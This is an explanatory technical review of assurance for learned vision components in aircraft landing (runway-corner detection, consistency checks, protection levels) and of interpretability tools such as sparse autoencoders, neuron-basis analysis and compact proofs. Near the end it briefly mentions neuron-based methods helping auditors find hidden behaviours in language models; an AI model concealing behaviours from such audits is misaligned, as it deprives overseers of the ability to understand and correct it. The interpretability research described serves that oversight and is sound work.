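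Much of the detail is still in draft. EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported plans for a second proposal in 2026. A draft of EASA's latest technical guidance followed in June 2026.

The US Federal Aviation Administration takes a similar position in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which requires developers to show that the technology is safe before anyone uses it in aviation. In a briefing the same year, the FAA (2024) said it would rely on existing regulation as far as possible and proceed in small steps.

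Both designs below depend on a clear operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the learned component must work. EASA's guidelines require applicants to demonstrate that this domain is complete (Stefani, 2026), but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that developers get no further guidance on how to define it.

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a domain for landing by camera. It runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold, within 3 degrees of the centreline as seen from the threshold. The aircraft can therefore be up to 314 metres to either side of the centreline at the start and 15 metres at the end. The yaw can reach 24 degrees either way at first and 18.5 degrees later. The domain includes only good weather, partly because some of the image sources cannot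 simulate anything else.

Such a domain is a list of factors with a range for each, much like a latent box. Covering each range separately is not enough, because encoders can fail on new combinations of familiar values.

### Valentin's framework

Valentin combines run-time error detection with an inherently safe design, the disentangled model, whose predictor reads only the content block. This design assumes that every picture has one right answer, that operating rules limit the offset and the yaw, and that the two pictures in a training pair share the factor named in their label. The label-free predictor also needs positions spread evenly over the range.

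For run-time error detection, Valentin considers uncertainty estimates, unfamiliar inputs, feature collapse and adversarial attacks, and writes several of the proposed tests as short programs.

One of these tests checks calibration, meaning that the stated uncertainty matches the actual errors. If a network gives 90% intervals for the offset, they should contain the true offset 90% of the time. A network can be calibrated overall but not in some conditions. Suppose its intervals contain the true offset in 95% of daytime pictures but only 55% of pictures at dusk. If one picture in eight is from dusk, the overall rate is exactly 90%. Valentin therefore also tests calibration within groups of pictures that share a property, such as the time of day.

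Feature collapse occurs when the encoder gives an unfamiliar picture nearly the same code as a familiar one, so a detector that reads only the code cannot tell them apart. Valentin's test withholds part of the data from training and checks that its codes remain distinct. The thesis also discusses bi-Lipschitz constraints, which limit how far the encoder $f$ can shrink or stretch distances:

$$c_1\|x-x'\| \le \|f(x)-f(x')\| \le c_2\|x-x'\|$$

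The left-hand inequality conflicts with the purpose of the content block. Two pictures taken from the same position, one in sun and one in snow, should have the same content code even though their pixels differ greatly. A detector of unfamiliar weather therefore has to use the style block or the picture itself.

The proposed model is an ensemble of encoders trained separately for the same task. Valentin deliberately makes the encoders different and combines them to predict position and detect unfamiliar inputs. Training pushes all the encoders towards the same answer on familiar pictures, but not on unfamiliar ones. If five encoders put the offset between 1.9 and 2.1 metres in clear weather but between −3 and 6 metres in snow, the system should reject the snow picture. Like any comparison between runs, this check fails if the encoders share a fault, such as relying on shadows.

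The thesis proposes this model but does not report a test of it, so it remains open whether the model would pass the thesis's own tests. The chapter on the model covers the training objective, the linear head and the ensemble, and the thesis's concluding section comes right after it. Valentin writes in the abstract that the model has all the desired properties, but in the list of contributions he writes only that it "aims to fulfill" the design principles.

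### Finding the corners of the runway

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) take the structure from known geometry instead. Their system works while the aircraft is approaching the runway.

A neural network finds the runway's four corners in the image. Their positions on the ground are known, so an ordinary optimisation program can compute the aircraft's pose (three position coordinates and three angles). It chooses the pose that would put the corners in the image closest to where the network found them. The pose includes the offset and the yaw, so the network doesn't have to learn them.

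For each corner, the network produces a coarse grid of scores and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. It estimates the corner's position as the probability-weighted average of the grid positions, so the estimate can fall between them. For example, if column 10 has a probability of 0.7 and column 11 has 0.3, the estimated column is 10.3.

The network also outputs a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate. The researchers train it with the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, which for a true coordinate $y$ and an estimate $\mu$ is, up to a constant,

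$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma$$

A small $\sigma$ makes the first term large when the estimate is wrong, while a large $\sigma$ always increases the second. The average loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the typical size of the error, so training pushes the network toward accurate uncertainty estimates.

The researchers trained three versions on LARD, a public set of runway images. The mean error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for the same networks with a conventional output layer. All the models processed 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop.

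The version they examined further was slightly overconfident, and they estimate that increasing every standard deviation by about 20% would correct this on the validation images. Those images came from a random split of the data, so the same runways may appear in training and validation. Bougacha and colleagues avoid this in their newer dataset by using different airports for training and testing.

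### Checking the corners against the runway's shape

A network can give a wrong output with low estimated uncertainty when an image is unlike its training data, so that estimate is not a sufficient check. Valentin and colleagues therefore adapt Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM), a method from satellite navigation. A satellite receiver usually has more measurements than it needs to calculate its position, and RAIM checks whether they are all consistent.

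For the runway, the test works as follows.

1. The network estimates two coordinates for each of the four corners, each with a standard deviation.
2. The program finds the pose that best fits these eight measurements, giving more weight to the more certain ones.
3. It calculates where the corners would appear from that pose.
4. It subtracts these positions from the network's estimates, divides each difference by its standard deviation, and adds up the squares.
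5. If the total exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the whole set of measurements.

If the errors are independent and Gaussian with the stated standard deviations, the total approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $8-6=2$ degrees of freedom, because the fit estimates six pose parameters from eight measurements. The probability of exceeding a threshold $t$ is then $e^{-t/2}$, so a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 pictures gives a threshold of about 23. At 30 pictures per second, that is about one false alarm an hour if the errors in successive pictures are independent.

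In one picture, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No pose fits both the true near corners and the false far ones, so the total was large and the test rejected the result. The researchers then added the same error to the predictions for all the validation pictures. The totals for correct predictions closely followed the theoretical distribution, and the totals for altered predictions were clearly separate. This is good evidence that the test detects one large, artificial fault, but it does not show how well the test detects smaller ones.

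The test can detect only errors that change the apparent shape of the runway. If all four corners shift ten pixels to the left, a slightly different yaw explains the shift, so the total hardly changes. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test gets worse as the errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated ones.

A similar problem arises with parallel runways. If the network finds the corners of a neighbouring runway of the same length and width, the corners fit perfectly, but the estimated position is wrong by the distance between the runways. This matters in practice because airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues. Another instrument would have to identify the runway in view.

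Calibration also affects the test. Increasing the standard deviations by 20% divides every total by 1.44, which reduces false alarms but makes real faults harder to detect.

### How large an undetected error could be

A small fault may remain below the threshold, so passing the test does not show how accurate the pose is. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) address this in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* with protection levels, another idea from satellite navigation. A protection level is a bound on the error that holds with a chosen probability even if a fault has gone undetected. The system compares it with an alert limit, the largest safe error. If the protection level is higher than the limit, the crew has to rely on other instruments.

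A fault in one corner has two effects. Part of it shifts the estimated pose, and the rest remains as a mismatch that the test can detect. The most dangerous faults shift the pose a lot but leave little mismatch. For one component of the pose, such as the offset, the protection level is

$$\text{PL} = g\,\bar\lambda + k\,\sigma$$

Here $g$ is the largest shift in the offset, per unit of mismatch, that a fault in any one corner can cause, and $\bar\lambda$ is the largest mismatch that the test could miss with the allowed probability. In the other term, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the offset due to ordinary noise, and $k$ is the safety margin for that noise.

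Beyer Bruvik and colleagues allow a risk of $10^{-5}$, split equally between faults and ordinary noise. They assume each corner is faulty in one picture in 10,000, so the probability of a single faulty corner is about $4\times10^{-4}$. The test may therefore miss up to $5\times10^{-6} / (4\times10^{-4})$, or 1.25%, of such faults. With the same false alarm rate as before, $\bar\lambda$ is about 7.0 and $k$ about 4.6. If the worst fault moves the offset by 3 metres per unit of mismatch, it can cause an undetected error of 21 metres, not counting the margin for noise.

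The researchers calculated protection levels for a simulated runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with one pixel of noise in each coordinate. The table shows the results at 2 kilometres from the runway.

| What the system estimates | Distance along the approach | Sideways offset and height |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angles | Over 700 m | 24 to 52 m |
| Position only, with angles from another instrument | Under 140 m | About 2.5 m and 6 m |

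With only the four runway corners and no other instrument, the sideways bound is about half the width of the runway. Knowing the aircraft's angles reduces it roughly tenfold. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues attribute the difference to roll and yaw, which are hard to estimate from the four corners. Sideways offset and yaw are again hard to separate, because both move the nearby runway sideways in the image.

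At 1 kilometre, increasing the number of points from four to 20 also reduced the bound on the distance along the approach from over 400 metres to about 32 metres.

These bounds depend on the assumed fault rate, which no one has measured yet. With four corners, the method can allow for only one faulty corner at a time. If each corner fails independently with probability $p$, the probability that two fail together is about $6p^2$, which is negligible at the assumed rate. But once $p$ reaches 0.13%, double faults alone use up the entire risk budget, and the method cannot give a finite bound.

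Faults may not be independent either. When the network misplaced the far end of the runway by 184 metres, two corners were wrong at once. The consistency test caught that error, but the protection level for four corners doesn't cover faults of this kind, which require at least five points.

### Proofs about keypoint detectors

Formal verification could replace part of this statistical argument. A tool would first prove that no image in a specified set can shift the neural network's estimate of a corner by more than, say, two pixels. A geometric calculation that doesn't involve the network would then convert this pixel limit into a limit on the pose.

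Luo and colleagues (2025) and Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) certify whole pipelines of this kind. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues note that these guarantees are not protection levels, because neither work considers separate fault hypotheses, divides a risk budget among them or compares the result with an alert limit. A proof could cover the expected conditions, and a protection level could cover faults outside them.

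### Learned factors or known geometry

| | Valentin's proposal (2022) | Keypoint system (2025–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of structure | Factors learned from pairs of pictures | Known runway corners and camera geometry |
| Training labels | Which content factor two pictures share | Pixel positions of four corners in every picture |
| Checks before flight | Separation of factors, calibration, withheld combinations | Pixel errors, calibration, protection levels along the approach |
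| Checks in flight | Disagreement between encoders, implausible jumps between frames | Fit between the corners and the runway, protection level against alert limit |
| Evidence | No reported test of the full model | Tests on LARD pictures, protection levels in simulation |

The keypoint system avoids the identifiability problem. The projection equations fix the meaning, sign and scale of the offset, so no coordinate can be a mixture of offset and yaw. An assessor can also inspect the calculation from corners to pose as they would any other software.

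Corner positions are more detailed labels than shared factors, but they are easy to produce for synthetic pictures because software can calculate them from the camera's position. The main difficulty is getting accurate coordinates for the corners. Bougacha and colleagues found that a public database usually placed them a few metres off, so they corrected the coordinates for each image source. Software could then label all the pictures from one source in a few minutes, but real footage still needs labelling by hand.

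The keypoint system relies on known geometry, which is available for runways but not for properties such as the severity of a lung disease. It also has no representation of style. It can report that the corners do not fit, but not that fog is the likely reason, and it cannot generate images for a proof that covers a range of lighting conditions.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions from a disentangled code

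If a code stores rain separately from the background, a detector might report which of the two is unfamiliar, and the system could choose its response to suit. In 2022, Ramakrishna and colleagues used the code of a β-VAE to detect unfamiliar pictures in which several properties vary. Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025), in *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, describe such results as promising and build on a weakly supervised VAE that Rahiminasab and others published in 2022.

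That VAE encodes rain and the background in separate coordinates. For each factor, the method groups the training codes into clusters, fits a Gaussian to each, and flags any new picture whose code has a low probability. Training requires groups of pictures that share a factor's value, but no examples of unfamiliar conditions.

The researchers tested the detector on pictures from a driving simulator and measured the AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 50%. The VAE's encoder scored 97% for rain and 88% for the background.

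The 2025 work makes this encoder small enough to share a vehicle's computer with other software. A smaller "student" network learns to imitate the original, with added constraints that keep the effects of each factor in the same coordinates. Removing half the neurons from each layer had these effects:

| | Original encoder | Student |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for rain | 97% | About 86% |
| AUROC for background | 88% | About 80% |
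| Size | 12.4 MB | 4.4 MB |
| Time per picture on a small computer | 132 ms | 54 ms |

Rahiminasab and colleagues say that this preserves performance, but the probability of ranking a pair of pictures wrongly for rain rises from 3% to about 14%. The guarantees in the title limit the student's average training losses on new data from the same distribution, but they do not ensure that it will detect a given share of unfamiliar pictures. The detectors cover only rain and background, the two factors for which the researchers grouped the training pictures, so a dirty lens might go unnoticed or appear as unfamiliar rain.

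### When a code hides the change

Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, tested unfamiliar-input detectors on a different kind of disentangled code. A network learned to classify skin lesions from one collection of images. Training also pushed its 16-number lesion code to hide whether an image came from that collection or a second one. An additional penalty, at one of three strengths, separated the lesion code from a context code.

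Tran then treated the second collection as the unfamiliar data and applied eight detectors to the lesion codes of 13 trained models. Five detectors measured the distance between a new code and the training codes. The other three used the classifier's outputs, a density estimate or a combination of methods. Their average AUROCs were between 0.39 and 0.45, which is worse than guessing. The strength of the penalty made little difference, except for a modest upward trend in one detector.

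The codes still contained information about the source of the images, since simple classifiers trained to tell the two collections apart reached AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.81 on the same codes. These classifiers had labelled examples from both collections, whereas the distance-based detectors used only the first. A team has no labelled examples of unforeseen conditions, so it cannot normally replace the detector with such a classifier.

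The detectors scored below 0.5 because images from the second collection tended to lie closer to the centres of the known classes than familiar images did, and so looked more typical. More of them fell near the centre of the most common class, which may be part of the reason, but Tran found that this did not fully explain the result.

An ordinary network did much better, with an average AUROC of 0.83 for the distance-based detectors, but it was a single model with a different design and a code of 2,048 numbers, so the comparison does not show that disentanglement caused the failure. The test was also unusually hard because training was aimed directly at hiding the difference the detectors were meant to detect. Rahiminasab and colleagues' encoder instead kept rain in separate coordinates, which may explain much of the contrast in results.

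Training pushes Valentin's content block, like Tran's lesion code, to ignore changes in style. A runway team should therefore not expect the block to reveal unfamiliar weather, even if it is well disentangled. Tran advises testing a detector directly on the kind of change that training teaches the code to ignore. The team could withhold one type of weather from training and, on that weather, compare a detector that uses only the content block with one that also uses the style block.

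## Finding factors inside large pretrained models

Valentin's design and the other weakly supervised methods shape a code during training. Many teams prefer to start from a large pretrained model, such as DINOv3 or a language model. They keep the encoder fixed and look for factors in its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each image or piece of text.

This task is harder to check. A simulator can supply the true offset for a runway picture, but no one has a similar record of the concepts a language model represents, or even knows how many there are. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers therefore usually work with codes much longer than the list of factors, a setting that also inflates scores such as MCC.

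### Sparse autoencoders

The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation vector $z$ of $p$ numbers, encodes it as a vector $c$ of $d$ numbers, and rebuilds $z$ from $c$. Unlike in a VAE, the code is overcomplete, meaning that $d$ is larger than $p$. A typical SAE has the form

$$c = \text{ReLU}(Wz + b), \qquad \text{loss} = \|z - Gc\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i$$

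ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and the penalty $\lambda$ pushes most of the remaining entries to 0. Each column of $G$ is a fixed direction, so the SAE describes every activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each direction, together with its coordinate, a feature. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of the code.

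| | Disentangling VAE | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pictures | Activations of a trained model |
| Code | Shorter than the input | Longer than the input |
| Nonzero coordinates for one input | Nearly all | A few |
| Decoder | Nonlinear network | Weighted sum of fixed directions |
| Pressure on the code | Stay close to an independent prior | Use few coordinates at once |

Sparsity works well for concepts that are absent from most inputs, such as a mention of Paris, but less well for offset and yaw, because every runway picture has a value for both.

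The sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong code. Suppose a model represents "city" and "Paris" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about Paris activates both. The correct code has two entries of 1 and a total penalty of $2\lambda$. But a single feature that points halfway between the two directions can produce the same activation vector with one entry of $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. The SAE then has a feature for "Paris, which is a city", and its "city" feature stays at 0 on text about Paris. Much as in the crosswind problem, this happens because "Paris" never occurs without "city", and the training objective rewards a code that merges features that occur together.

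### Whether the features recur

If an SAE finds the factors a model uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs that differed only in the random seed. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. The problem occurred in three language models. SAEs with the penalty above were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break activations down, but does not give a complete list of the model's true features.

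Song and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, that researchers should measure and report this agreement as a matter of course. Their score compares two dictionaries with columns $g_i$ and $g'_i$, all of length 1:

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left| g_i^\top g'_{\pi(i)} \right|$$

Here $\pi$ pairs each feature of one dictionary with a feature of the other. The score is an MCC that compares two training runs with each other, rather than a learned code with the true factors. With suitable design choices, TopK SAEs reached 0.80 on a language model's activations.

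The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one is a count of matching features and the other is an average similarity. If 70% of features matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of one third, the average would also be 0.80. In synthetic data with known features, Song and colleagues found that higher agreement went with better recovery of those features. Recovery can't be checked this way in real activations, where the true features are unknown. Agreement between runs shows only statistical identifiability, so two SAEs could agree on the merged Paris feature.

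### When a sparse code is unique

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, ask which assumptions would make the features unique. They treat concept extraction as the problem of identifying a generative model, in which concepts follow some distribution and a decoder turns them into activations. Suppose two such models produce the same activations, and let $\tau$ be the function that converts one model's concepts into the other's. Two sets limit what $\tau$ can be. $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{Q})$ contains the functions that can turn one permitted distribution of concepts into another, and $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{K})$ contains those that a permitted decoder can undo. Under some technical conditions, the concepts are identifiable up to a group of changes $\mathcal{G}$ if

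$$\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{Q}) \cap \mathcal{T}(\mathcal{K}) \subseteq \mathcal{G}$$

Linear ICA shows how the theorem works. A linear decoder can undo any invertible linear mixture. If the concepts are independent with equal variance, only rotations and reflections remain, and if at most one concept is Gaussian, only reorderings remain. (Changes of sign also meet these conditions, though Squires and Ravikumar leave them out of their statement.)

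For sparse codes, identifiability depends on the spark of the dictionary $G$, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If at most $s$ concepts are active at once and the spark is greater than $2s$, the dictionary is identifiable up to reordering and rescaling of its columns.

Three different directions in a plane are a simple example. Any two are linearly independent, but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. If only one concept is active at a time, the condition requires a spark above 2, which holds. The activations then lie on three lines, which give the directions. If two concepts can be active at once, the activations fill the plane, and many other sets of three directions fit them equally well.

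An ordinary SAE does not come with this guarantee. Its training does not enforce the spark condition, although Squires and Ravikumar say researchers can check for identifiability afterwards. The theorem also assumes a strict limit on the number of active concepts, whereas many SAEs only penalise activity. It further requires that every set of $s$ concepts can occur together, which is false in language whenever one concept excludes another or implies it, as "Paris" implies "city".

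### Differences between paired texts

Weak supervision offers another way to pin down the features. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, train on pairs of texts that differ in several concepts, without labels for which ones. Their sparse shift autoencoder encodes the difference between the two activation vectors. If a linear decoder $G$ maps concepts to activations, then

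$$\tilde z - z = G\,(\tilde c - c)$$

Everything the two texts share cancels out, so the code only has to represent what changed. This approach combines two ideas from weakly supervised vision models. Locatello and colleagues use sparse changes that are unknown to the model, and Ahuja and colleagues associate repeated actions with constant steps in the code.

Suppose a third of the pairs change only the language, a third only the formality, and a third both, by unrelated amounts. A code with one coordinate for each concept needs 1.33 nonzero entries per pair on average. A code that stores the sum and the difference of the two needs 2, because either change alters both coordinates. Sparsity therefore selects the separated code. If every pair changed both concepts, both codes would need two entries and sparsity would favour neither.

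Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that sufficiently varied changes identify the concepts up to reordering and rescaling. They tested the method on synthetic data and on pairs of real texts, using activations from Llama 3.1. The learned directions let them steer the model by changing one concept in an activation vector while leaving the others alone, which is close to a test of restrictiveness. As with the runway, the guarantee covers only concepts that vary within the pairs. The method also requires pairs that differ in few enough ways, and these are easier to collect or write for language or grammatical gender than for a concept nobody has thought of.

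### Independent components of a trained model

ICA needs neither pairs nor a longer code. Nelson and colleagues also used it to align separate training runs of pretrained models other than ResNet-18. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, matching coordinates one to one left an error of 22% of the code's diameter. The best rotation lowered the error to 15%, but ICA lowered it only to 20%, a quarter of the improvement possible with a rotation. For masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, ICA achieved up to nearly 60% of the possible improvement.

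A larger experiment tested whether the rearranged code was more useful. OpenPhenom is a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Biologists want to know whether switching off a gene has changed the cells, but the images also differ between laboratory plates for technical reasons. In the runway example's terms, the effect of switching off the gene is content and the plate is style. Nelson and colleagues trained boosted trees on 80% of the plates to tell altered cells from unaltered ones, then tested the trees on the remaining plates, using four versions of the same code.

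| Gene switched off | Original code | Whitened | Whitened, random rotation | Whitened, then ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.725 | 0.749 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.679 | 0.705 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.792 | 0.815 |

The numbers are AUROCs. Whitening makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. The last two columns differ only by a rotation, so comparing them directly tests the effect of arrangement, which the earlier robustness studies did not do. ICA scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a random rotation for all six genes in the study.

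The benefit is real but small, and the test conditions favoured it. Boosted trees gain more from a well-aligned code than a linear head would. OpenPhenom had also trained on this image collection, so the encoder, unlike the trees, had already seen the plates. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that arrangement helps a predictor when the encoder has already seen the new conditions. It does not show whether any single coordinate represents a biological process.

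### What a model's predictions determine

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives an exact test of when a model's predictions determine a property of its representation, so that a team need not inspect the code. For example, a team might infer from good predictions in every condition that the representation is free of irrelevant information. Write the model as $f = c \circ h$, where $h$ is now the encoder and $c$ the head. Many pairs $(h, c)$ produce the same predictor $f$, and together they form its fiber. The predictions determine a property of the representation exactly when that property is the same for every permitted pair in the fiber.

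Most properties of interest fail the test if the class of permitted models is broad. Take a content block that holds only the offset, and add a coordinate for the height of the sun:

$$h'(x) = (h(x),\ \text{sun}(x)), \qquad c'(u, v) = c(u)$$

The new head does not use the extra coordinate, so every prediction stays the same. Testing the predictions therefore cannot distinguish the code that contains style from the one that does not.

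Sevetlidis applied this construction to standard image datasets. On OfficeHome, which contains pictures of objects in several visual styles, adding a label for the style raised the accuracy of a linear probe for style from 67% to 100% without changing any of the model's predictions. This result follows directly from the construction, but it shows that a linear probe can find information in a model that the model never uses.

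Restricting the permitted models can make the property identifiable. If the head gives different outputs for different codes, the code changes with the weather exactly when the prediction does. Valentin's design can meet this condition because it has one content coordinate per factor. If each estimate always rises or always falls with its own coordinate, a team can test whether the content block responds to style by checking whether the estimates do. A large pretrained model has thousands of activations and a much shorter output, so its predictions alone cannot show whether the activations respond to style. The team has to measure the activations, then change them to find out which ones affect the output.

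Another experiment used Waterbirds, an image dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds, in which the background, water or land, is a spurious cue. Sevetlidis trained classifiers with several methods, running each method ten times, and selected models with similar overall performance.

| Training | Accuracy | Probe for background | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 88.7% | 59.0% |
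| Narrow bottleneck | 88.3% | 82.1% | 55.2% |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8% | 85.5% | 54.5% |
| Penalty for responding to image alterations | 89.0% | 89.3% | 63.1% |

The two methods that removed some background information did no better than ordinary training on the worst group, which is the combination of bird and background where a model is least accurate. The model with the best accuracy on that group kept slightly more background information. Accuracy on the worst group varies by about 8 to 12 points between runs, so the order of the models is uncertain. The bottlenecks also left most of the background information in place, so this is a weak test of Valentin's claim about codes that contain no style. The results do suggest that removing part of the style information has little benefit by itself.

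### Whether neurons are already the factors

SAEs became popular because researchers had given up on the simpler idea of treating each neuron as a factor. Anthropic (2023) explained that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads unrelated concepts across the same neurons.

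Several results from 2026 challenge this picture. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons describe its computation as sparsely as SAE features do. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. For instance, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable, but 99 to 100% are in a model of the same size, trained on the same data, with later architectural improvements. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

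Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related patterns during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

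The size of the advance is hard to judge. Cammarata's earlier work, from 2023, had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that 1.7% and 90% are not comparable. A closer comparison is Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Even this comparison depends heavily on what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines it too loosely. A broad enough description can cover almost any two inputs, so a description is more convincing if it predicts new cases. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests descriptions in this way, with random directions as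 a baseline, and concludes that neurons can be described concisely and predicted.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in work at Anthropic titled *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, approached the question by examining what neurons output. In a language model, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to a running total that the layers share, so it can respond to unrelated inputs and still contribute the same thing. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

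If these findings hold up, a team studying a pretrained model could use the model's own neurons as its dictionary instead of training an SAE, whose features depend on the random seed and leave some of the activations unexplained. Early practical results are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

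An interpretable neuron also differs from a disentangled coordinate, since many neurons can share one factor, and a neuron for V shapes responds to several kinds of object. Nanda's main concern is completeness. Someone may understand part of what a neuron does but can't easily guarantee that nothing is missing, because a harmless neuron could have a different role in combination with others. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely, towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

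### From explanations to proofs

A formal proof has to cover every input, so it needs the completeness that Nanda doubts. The Transformer Circuits Thread paper *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the hope of reading a network's weights like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. Researchers have turned such descriptions into proofs, but only for very small networks.

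Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied transformers with a single attention layer that find the largest of $K$ numbers. Running the model on every possible input would prove its accuracy, but four numbers between 0 and 63 give $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, sequences, and each extra number multiplies the count by 64. A compact proof uses an understanding of the weights to cover many inputs at once.

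A simplified model shows how this works. Suppose it gives each number $t$ in the sequence a score $s(t)$, assigns it a weight proportional to $e^{s(t)}$, and answers with the number that has the most weight. If the score of the largest number exceeds every other score by at least $\Delta$, its share of the weight is at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-\Delta}}$$

This is more than half when $\Delta$ exceeds $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, so the answer is certain to be right in that case. If the scores of any two numbers at least 2 apart differ by more than 1.1, with the larger number scoring higher, then the answer is right for every sequence except possibly those that contain both the maximum and the number just below it. Checking this condition takes 62 comparisons. The proof covers $63^4 + 1$ sequences, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 93.9%. The model may well be right on the rest, but proving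 it would take a longer argument.

Gross and colleagues found the same trade-off in real models. They wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to models from 151 random seeds, with four values of $K$. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the model works, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

The main obstacle was an accumulation of small errors with no apparent structure. Suppose an explanation of a layer is wrong by up to 0.01 for each of 10,000 neurons. If the errors have random signs, they typically add up to about 1. But a proof that doesn't use any information about the signs has to allow for a total of 100, which can easily make the bound worthless. Interval arithmetic has the same weakness when it combines a dim value for one pixel with a bright value for another, even though the two can never occur together.

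In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later extended the approach to networks with one hidden layer that combine two elements of a mathematical group. They concentrated on a group with 120 elements, which gives 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Explanations from earlier work gave them no useful bound on accuracy.

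Both tasks have a simple exact answer and a finite list of inputs, whereas nobody can write down the correct response to every text or picture. The neuron findings do not remove that difficulty. They give short descriptions of what most neurons do in models with billions of parameters. A proof that uses a description such as "adds John" would also need a limit on everything else the neuron can contribute, for every input in the set.
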